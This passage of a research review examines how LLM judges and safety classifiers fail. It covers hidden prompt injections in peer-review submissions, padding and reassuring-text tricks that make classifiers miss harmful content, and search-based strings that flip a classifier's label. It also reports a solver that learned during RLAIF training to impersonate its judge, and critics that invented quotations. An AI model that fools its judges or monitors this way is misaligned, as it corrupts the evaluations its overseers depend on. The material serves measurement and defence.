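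These tests didn't include attackers who knew which defence they faced. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, describe a detection prompt that caught many fixed instructions but became less effective when the attacker could adapt to it. They also note that software can find hidden text by comparing how a document looks with the text extracted from it. That check can't detect persuasive style, which involves no hidden text.

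Another approach is to keep the manipulated text away from the model that makes the final decision. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several automated review systems on altered versions of 50 rejected papers. One system's scores changed only slightly, possibly because the model that combined its reviews never received the inserted instruction. A second system also looked resistant, but it gave nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6, so its scores were unlikely to change much.

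Commercial judges may have defences that outsiders can't inspect. Li, Xu and colleagues tried to manipulate Alibaba's PAI-Judge with a single flawed answer, and their standard methods had little effect. When they added irrelevant padding to an optimised answer, the overall score varied with the amount of padding, from about 4 to 8 out of 10 on one version of the service and from about 1 to 8 on another. The padding made the scores erratic and sometimes too high, but they tested only one answer, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

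### Whether pairwise judging is safer

Pairwise judging is plausibly safer than pointwise judging because a manipulated answer has to beat a competitor that its author can't see, rather than just raise its own score. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, recommend pairwise judging as a defense. They state that manipulation changed comparative verdicts less often than scores, but they don't report separate success rates for the two formats.

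RobustJudge's figures of 94.6% and 51.1% measure different things, so the gap between them may not support the claim. The pointwise figure includes small score increases that might never change a decision, while the pairwise figure includes mistakes the judge would have made anyway. A fairer test would count how often the judge prefers the manipulated answer to the same reference in each format, and subtract how often it prefers the unmanipulated answer.

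RobustJudge also found that OpenChat picked a manipulated answer as the best less often when it had more candidates, with the largest drop between two and three. Part of this decline would be expected by chance, since a random choice would pick the manipulated answer half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three.

In studies of style and misleading answers, by contrast, judges did worse when they compared answers than when they scored them separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding distracting features, such as an assertive tone, to answers changed pairwise preferences far more often than it changed which answer had the higher absolute score. In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), a judge was right on 46% of 319 misleading LLMBar pairs when it scored the answers separately, 42% when it compared them, and 29% when it reasoned before comparing them.

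The difference in quality between the answers may explain these conflicting results. RobustJudge pairs a poor answer with a good one, so a manipulation has to overcome a large gap. When two answers are about equally good, a small manipulation can decide a pairwise verdict, whereas separate scores may stay tied. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave identical scores to both answers in 67% of pairs. Pairwise judging recovered real differences in quality that these ties had hidden, but the same sensitivity could let style decide a close comparison.

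### Larger judges and mixed panels

Larger models don't reliably resist manipulation better. In RobustJudge, the average success rate of attacks on JudgeLM fell from 77% with 7 billion parameters to 62% with 13 billion, but the rate was 92% for the much larger gpt-oss-120B.

Maloyan and Namiot count a manipulation as successful if it moves a score by at least 2 points or changes a comparative verdict. Manipulations succeeded slightly more often against the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 (66%) than against the 27-billion version (62%), but they changed the larger model's verdict more often (45% compared with 30%). Against the two proprietary models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, they succeeded 37% and 34% of the time.

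A test with newer models suggests that model family matters more than size. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review 898 machine-learning papers from three conferences, with and without one hidden instruction. The table covers papers that scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, and gives the range across the three conferences.

| Reviewer model | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
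|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8–22% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29–46% | 27–46% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36–78% | 25–68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–96% | 26–94% |

The small GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku were much more resistant than the far larger Qwen3 235B. Some of the difference in the last column comes from how strict the reviewers were to begin with. GPT-5.4 gave most papers less than 8, while Gemini 3 Flash gave 56% to 87% of papers at least 8 without manipulation. The smallest rises may also include chance variation, because the study compared one clean review with one manipulated review and did not repeat the clean one.

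All these results come from one hidden instruction, and its effect on Gemini 3 Flash changed substantially with the wording. The low figures for GPT-5.4 are therefore evidence that it resists a simple instruction, but not that it resists manipulation in general.

Panels of different models could help if a manipulation that works on one judge fails on the others. Maloyan and Namiot found that manipulations developed for one open model worked on another open model 51–63% of the time, but on GPT-4 or Claude only 22–35% of the time. Their most effective manipulation, which was search-based, had an average success rate of 59% against single judges, 27% against a mixed panel of five and 19% against a panel of seven.

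Majority voting alone can't easily explain this improvement. If the five judges failed independently at their reported rates of 43–74%, a majority would fail 66% of the time, more often than the average judge. The benefit may come from the median score, because a 2-point change in either direction counts as a successful attack and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The choice of panel members could also matter. The paper names only five judge models, so the panel of seven must have repeated some or included others.

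### Hidden instructions in peer review

The best-documented attempts to manipulate judges in real use come from scientific peer review. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries (Crouse, 2025, *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments*). Most of the papers were in computer science. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in the Dutch university news site Cursor, reports that one author withdrew his paper, while another defended the text as protection against "lazy reviewers" who shouldn't be using AI.

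Such instructions have since appeared in other fields. In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted a biomechanics journal article containing them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found an instruction in a preprint's figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph.

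These cases show that some authors try to manipulate AI reviewers, but not that they succeed. A hidden instruction can change a decision only if a reviewer gives the paper to a model, the model receives the hidden text and follows it, the reviewer keeps the result, and the editor relies on that review. Wang and colleagues conclude that evidence of changed conference or journal decisions "remains limited".

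Several of these steps happened in practice at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid their own instructions in every submission, telling a language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. The phrases exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers.

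The true number of violations was probably higher, because reviewers could find the hidden text or edit the phrases out. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. But a model that follows a hidden instruction to insert a harmless phrase may not follow one to change its verdict.

ICML treats instructions from authors as misconduct. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, a single attempt can get every submission by the same author rejected, even if some co-authors didn't know about it. NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference, also hid instructions to catch AI-written reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the instructions. Hidden text in a reviewer's copy therefore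 no longer proves that the authors put it there.

### Better presentation of the same research

Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hidden prompts. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) revised how papers were presented but kept their scientific content fixed. Scores from three reviewer models rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, since repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.10–0.28 points. The reviewers often echoed a paper's own description of its importance.

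Rewording only the abstract can raise the rating an AI reviewer gives a paper. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026), the strongest rewording method succeeded on about 38% of papers. Ratings rose by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The success rate was above 50% for papers whose first AI review recommended rejection. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, because papers selected for a low first score would tend to score higher on a second review even if nothing changed.

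Gal found that clearer writing raised a paper's scores for soundness and significance as well as presentation. Clearer writing may justify a higher presentation score, but the research was the same. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych that altered 133 accepted papers. Edits that broke the support for a paper's claims and superficial edits did not clearly differ in their effect on AI reviewers' scores.

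## Checks of safety judges against human labels

When a jailbreak study relies on a safety judge, the judge's errors become errors in the reported attack success rate. The judge may make mistakes on ordinary responses, or make more when responses differ from those its developers tested. An attack may also try so many candidates that it finds one the judge misclassifies.

### How a jailbreak study produces its success rate

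A jailbreak study starts with a list of harmful requests. A jailbreak method alters each request, the tested model responds, and the judge labels the response. The study then combines the labels into an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rate is usually the share of requests for which the attack succeeded, not the share of attempts, so it depends on how many attempts each request gets.

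Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second generated only one. To see how much repetition alone could achieve, they sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with a single attempt, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts, although its judge was not identical to theirs.

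A judge can also make two equally safe models look different, even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, so it reports that 46% of responses are harmful. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%.

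Judges also differ in what they count as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues then applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. One researcher labelled all the responses and found similar attack success rates for Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%).

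The HarmBench classifier, a widely used safety judge, made Llama 2 look more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), mainly because it missed misinformation written by Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned weapons. Only the second difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. According to all eight evaluators, an attack that suppressed refusals inside the model was more effective than the one used here by at least 58 percentage points. The choice of judge may explain a difference of a few points but is unlikely to explain one that large.

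### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

The two main kinds of safety judge are trained classifiers and prompted judges. A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to recognise harmful text. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, is a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters that reads a request and a response and decides whether the response carries out the harmful behaviour. A prompted judge is a general chat model with a grading instruction. Evaluators can change its definition of harm by editing the prompt, but its safety training may make it refuse to grade.

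*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small prompted judges on 596 responses. Three people labelled each response, and a majority labelled 45% of the responses harmful. In the table, precision is the share of responses flagged by the judge that people also labelled harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from these figures.

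| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore produce a success rate of 53% or 3%. Gao recommends trained classifiers over prompted judges, but the comparison gave the classifier an advantage. The responses came from the set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate the classifier, and the prompted judges were small models with a short instruction that Gao had not tuned.

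Judges with better prompts can match or beat the HarmBench classifier. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared the classifier with five prompting methods, which all used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model without safety refusals. On 400 responses labeled by three annotators, JADES, which splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, was 92.3% accurate. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, scored 89.5%, and the HarmBench classifier scored 88.3%. The order was the same on another 330 responses that contained no refusals.

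Methods that asked for a single overall verdict did worse. One of them, JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Mu's results support giving the judge a more structured task, though the lead over the classifier is small. JADES's developers also created the first dataset and may have built similar ideas about harm into both. That is a less likely explanation for JADES's lead, because it also led on the second set, which another group built.

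The same classifier can also err in opposite directions on different data. In Gao's study, the HarmBench classifier caught nearly all the harmful responses but flagged too many safe ones. In Wan and colleagues' study, it missed 21 of 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged only six safe ones. A prompted GPT-4o with explicit criteria agreed most closely with the human labels in that study (kappa = 0.81). Those labels reflect one person's view of harm, so some of the classifier's misses may come from a different definition of harm.

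### Changes in style and added text

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (*Know Thy Judge*, 2025) tested whether changes that leave the harmful content in place affect four trained classifiers. They used 100 responses, 50 harmful and 50 safe according to the majority of three annotators. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. A person then labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and matched those labels at least 99% of the time.

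A separate test added text to the original responses without changing them. One addition claimed that the response was safe. The others were harmless passages that resembled a refusal, placed either after the response or on both sides of it. The table shows each classifier's false-negative rate, the share of harmful responses it labelled safe.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Story | Claim of safety | Long text after | Text before and after |
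|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 50% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate classifier on the unaltered responses, but it missed all 50 harmful ones when either type of harmless text was added. It also stopped flagging safe responses as harmful, so it labelled everything safe. A low attack success rate measured with WildGuard could therefore mean that the tested model surrounded harmful content with reassuring text.

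Changes of style had less dramatic effects. With 50 harmful responses, each miss changes the miss rate by 2 percentage points. The story version raised HarmBench's misses from six to 18, which is hard to attribute to chance. WildGuard's rose from one to six, which could be due to chance, since McNemar's test would give a p-value of at least 0.06. The bulleted version slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers, so a change of format doesn't always make judging harder.

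### Why two studies of classifiers seem to disagree

Gao also added harmless text to harmful responses, but the trained classifier was robust to it. The four additions were a brief refusal, friendly remarks before and after the response, an educational framing and a fictional framing. For each judge, Gao took the harmful responses it had correctly flagged and counted how many it labelled safe after an addition.

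| Judge | Responses tested | Changed by the refusal | Changed by at least one addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | about 263 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 175 | 38.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 47 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 16 | 87.5% | 100% |

The additions had not made the responses safer. Two people independently checked 80 of the responses that had changed label and, after resolving five disagreements, found harmful content in all 80. In two of the five disagreements, the opening refusal had misled one annotator too.

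Gao did not test WildGuard, so these results do not contradict WildGuard's 100% false-negative rate. The only trained classifier in Gao's study was HarmBench's, and the results for it largely agree with those of Eiras and colleagues, who found that its false-negative rate stayed at 12% when they put harmless text before and after a response.

Gao's additions were also shorter, at one or a few sentences, while those of Eiras and colleagues ran to one or more paragraphs. Even the HarmBench classifier, which resisted short additions, missed 94% of harmful responses when Eiras and colleagues extended the text after the response to at least 8,000 characters.

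The data and measures may explain some of the remaining difference. Gao used the classifier's own validation set and counted only responses that the classifier had initially labelled correctly. Eiras and colleagues used responses from a different benchmark and counted every harmful one, including those the classifier had initially missed.

Together, the studies show that the HarmBench classifier resists short additions better than the small prompted judges do, but they do not show that trained classifiers in general are robust. The evidence against prompted judges is also limited to small models. Those with low recall rarely labeled anything harmful, so many of their correct verdicts may have been borderline and easy to reverse.

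Eiras and colleagues tested one prompted judge, the 8-billion-parameter Selene Mini. Adding a claim that the response was safe raised the judge's false-negative rate from 6% to 90% and its false-positive rate from 16% to 90%. The claim almost reversed the judge's labels, perhaps by confusing it about which answer meant "harmful". Adding longer harmless text raised the false-negative rate less, to 34–42%. Neither study tested these additions on a large prompted judge.

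An attacker who can inspect a classifier can also fool it more directly. Gao used the HarmBench classifier's weights to search for a short string that would make it label a harmful response safe. The search succeeded on 21 of 30 responses that the classifier had confidently flagged (70%, 95% interval 54% to 86%), and Gao expects a longer search to do better. This success rate is for a deliberate attack and does not measure how often ordinary jailbreaks fool the classifier.

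### When attacks, models and content change

Developers usually check a safety judge once, on a fixed set of responses, and researchers then use it on new attacks and models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues tested how well four trained judges perform under such changes. They used 100 requests from HarmBench, four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five attack methods, one of which repeatedly sampled responses to the unaltered requests.

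The researchers and paid annotators labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. A second check of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. To compare the judges, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each attack and model, so random labels would be right half the time.

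The judges were right on about 57% of responses on average. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. With unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In Gao's study, the classifier had been 90% accurate on its own validation set.

Changing the score at which a judge calls a response harmful did not help much. On Llama's responses, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, while guessing would give 50%.

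The way the researchers chose responses for labelling explains at least part of the low accuracy. To save effort, they labelled only responses that another judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and every harmless response that remained was one that StrongREJECT had got wrong. By the paper's counts, annotators called only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups.)

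The study therefore shows that judges do badly on responses that another judge has already mislabeled. Their accuracy on all responses could be much higher. If a judge correctly labels 900 plain refusals out of 1,000 responses, and 57% of the other 100, its overall accuracy is about 96%. The attack success rate could still be badly wrong, because it depends heavily on those 100 responses.

The selection also makes it hard to isolate the effect of new attacks. Among Llama's responses, those to requests that no attack had altered were some of the hardest to judge. The differences between attacks, models and topics are better evidence that a judge's accuracy varies with the data, though StrongREJECT may also have filtered each group differently.

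*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives another sign that judges' error rates on one set of responses don't carry over to another. On 859 human-labelled responses, its group of prompted judges missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, the main test would have reported at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, even for perfectly safe models. It reported 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without one, so the judges must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the main test.

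The 37.9% figure can't be used to correct the benchmark's results, and the true error rates in the main test remain unknown. Maple and colleagues argue that comparing each model with a fixed reference model removes errors common to both, but they acknowledge that it doesn't remove errors that vary between models, attacks or topics.

### Selecting the judge's mistakes

Some attacks try thousands of variations of a request and count as successful if the judge flags even one response, so a small false-positive rate can greatly inflate the reported success rate. Suppose a model refuses every time, the judge wrongly flags 1% of its refusals, and the mistakes are independent. The reported success rate would be 1% with one attempt per request and 98% with 392 attempts.

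Real mistakes are not independent, since a judge may wrongly flag many responses to one request and none to another. But the selection effect can still be large. Schwinn and colleagues tested Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and can use up to 10,000 attempts. In one comparison of five attacks, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected for false positives. Another attack used a judge's scores to guide its search, which could also lead it towards responses the judge gets wrong.

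Repeated sampling does not always inflate an attack's measured success rate. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people relabelled 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. Correcting for false positives lowered the success rate considerably in some settings, but it often affected attacks with repeated sampling less than those without it. Most successful runs contained several harmful responses, so one mistaken label did not change whether the run counted as a success.

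The two findings are compatible. A single response flagged in thousands of attempts could easily have been flagged by mistake, while many flagged responses from fewer attempts are more likely to include at least one that is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Their correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, which can make an attack look much weaker than it is when a request has several flagged responses. If precision is 22% and mistakes are independent, one flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, but the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 71%. Checking only one flagged response per request by hand would have the same problem, so a human check should cover several.

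### Remedies and the evidence for them

Gao also recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. On the 596 labelled responses, this reduces the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. It doesn't help with Qwen2.5 7B, whose reported 8% falls only slightly, because that judge's main problem is missed harm. The Rogan–Gladen correction also accounts for misses, but with a judge this weak it would magnify errors in the reported rate about sixfold.

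Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each tested model and jailbreak method. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing this. Its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, rates how far a response complies, how relevant it is and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. A response counts as a success only if it passes all three checks.

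This judge agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of 600 jailbreak attempts. It flagged only 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones. The agreement figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers re-examined only the cases where the judge disagreed with the original label. The judge missed successful jailbreaks about equally often for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, so these errors should not greatly distort a comparison of the two models.

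The share of successes that the judge missed varied more by topic, from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as "universal" in a topic only if it succeeds on at least 75% of requests. If the judge missed 33% of every jailbreak's successes in biology, a jailbreak that always worked there would score about 67% and fall short. Readers need the breakdown by topic to notice this.

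A smaller sample can be enough to check one conclusion. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compared jailbreaks that used different images. A person labelled 250 responses, oversampled near the judge's cutoff, where a small change in score would change the label. The judge agreed with the person only 80% of the time, but replacing its labels with human ones would have changed the jailbreak success rates by at most about 7 percentage points and reversed none of the study's main comparisons.

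The direction of the errors also needs checking. The errors of Timm and colleagues' judge were mostly successful jailbreaks that it missed. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), judges that read records of AI agents' actions agreed with human reviewers in 94% and 98% of sampled cases, and in every disagreement the judge had wrongly counted an attack as successful.

Using more judges gives limited protection against errors because the judges can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that their four judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. On responses that three of the judges had mislabelled, the remaining judge's accuracy fell well below its usual level, to 17% in one case. Reporting results under several evaluators, as Wan and colleagues suggest, still helps to find conclusions that depend on the judge, but agreement between evaluators doesn't show that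 they are right.

Another proposal is to use only requests whose responses are easy to judge. Schwinn and colleagues built ReliableBench from the 41 of 100 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Some of this gain would appear by chance, because they chose the requests and measured the improvement with the same labels. Leaving out the other 59 could also remove subtle kinds of harm that a safety test ought to cover.

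Gao recommends testing the judge itself with at least one alteration that leaves the harm in place. The WildGuard result is the best argument for this, because measuring ordinary accuracy did not reveal the failure. The test should use additions of different lengths, since the HarmBench classifier passed with short ones but failed with very long ones.

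## Experiments that add a debate before the verdict

When models argue opposing sides before the verdict, their arguments can correct the judge or mislead it.

### Why opposing arguments might help

The idea of having AI systems debate before a judge decides comes from *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge may recognise an error it could not have found alone. For example, if one debater claims that a program works for every input, the other can refute the claim with a single input on which the program fails.

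The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The assumption fails if a refutation takes more space or skill than the honest debater has, or if the judge finds a confident falsehood more convincing than its refutation.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues gave debaters a passage that the judge could not see, and debate beat consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this advantage weakened when the judge could also read the passage. Some of the benefit therefore came from passing evidence to the judge rather than from better checking.

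Another early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. But the judge did almost as well when two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, so it apparently gained more from reading both cases than from the debaters' replies to each other.

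### A debate from first argument to verdict

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, modelled their protocol on a courtroom. Suppose two chatbots have explained inflation and an evaluator wants to know which explanation is better. The multi-round version of D3 works as follows:

1. One advocate for each explanation writes the most persuasive case it can.
2. A judge scores both cases for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and reasoning, and gives feedback. The harness hides which model wrote each case.
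3. Each advocate reads the feedback and its opponent's last argument, then revises its case.
4. The debate ends when the gap between the scores stops changing, or when it reaches a limit on rounds or text.
5. Five jurors read the whole transcript and vote separately. Each has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur. The judge's scores break any tie.

In a cheaper version with a single round, three advocates per answer write their cases in parallel, and the harness combines them. GPT-4-Turbo played every role in the main tests. The table shows how often each method agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench.

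| Method | Agreement with humans | Average tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 4,650 |

The debate may have contributed little to this improvement. When Harrasse and colleagues reduced the jury to one juror without a persona, agreement was 72.5%, the same as for the single judge. Five jurors without personas reached 81.3%, and adding personas raised this to 85.1%. The one-juror comparison measures the debate's effect only if that juror read the debate, in which case the arguments gave it no advantage.

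The size of the jury effect is also surprising, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If five votes were independent and each was right 72.5% of the time, the majority would be right 87% of the time. For the jury to reach 81.3%, the jurors' errors would have to be far less correlated than those Yang and colleagues found when they sampled judges repeatedly on LLMBar.

Further rounds made little difference. Of 1,200 multi-round debates, 58% stopped by the second round, and forcing debates to continue after the scores had settled changed only 6% of verdicts. Harrasse and colleagues also prove that if the expected score gap approaches the true difference in quality as rounds continue, the actual gap does too. A persuasive advocate for the worse answer could make that assumption false.

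### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler design on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A proposer solves the problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with the solution. Both then argue their positions, so neither has to argue against its own conclusion. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution, labels the solution correct or incorrect.

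The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The last column, based on a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, with the figure for consultancy before the figure for debate.

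| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

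In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking the work. The other two critics had no clear advantage over their judges, which often summarised the criticism instead of testing it. Because a stronger critic and a judge that kept checking occurred in the same pairings, the experiment can't show whether one matters more.

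Where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges accepted incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. The gain also depended on the judge's prompt. Consultancy worked better with a simpler prompt, which reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairings that benefited from debate, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a cheaper pipeline with one answer, one independent critique and one verdict.

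### Debate as a training signal

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward for training a model. A judge that performs well at first may do worse during this training, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking.

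In one experiment, a single Gemini model was trained both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answers were correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The baseline used the same judge without a critic.

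In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. Nobody had told the solver to attack the judge, but it learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, which is in effect a form of prompt injection. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track the correct answers, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy was 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed 45% of the gap between them. Staying near the peak may matter more than the extra 2 points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

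Part of the improvement may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate for debate, and only half of each training batch taught the model to solve problems. Either change could delay reward hacking. In preliminary tests, adding a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than the baseline.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques when it had no word limit, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues controlled this with limits of up to 150 words, though such limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even when they used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly.

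In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was weakened but gave no advantage with the standard judge. They weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply kept the verdicts accurate for longer and improved the solver's accuracy.

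### Competing and cooperating debaters

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of instructions for debaters. Competitive debaters defend assigned positions and try to win. Consensus-seeking debaters try to agree. Collaborative debaters add missing evidence, check quotations against the source and acknowledge their opponent's correct points.

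The task was to find errors in GPT-4's responses. Chen and colleagues used the F2 score, which gives more weight to recall than to precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The table gives average scores over ten runs. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
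| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

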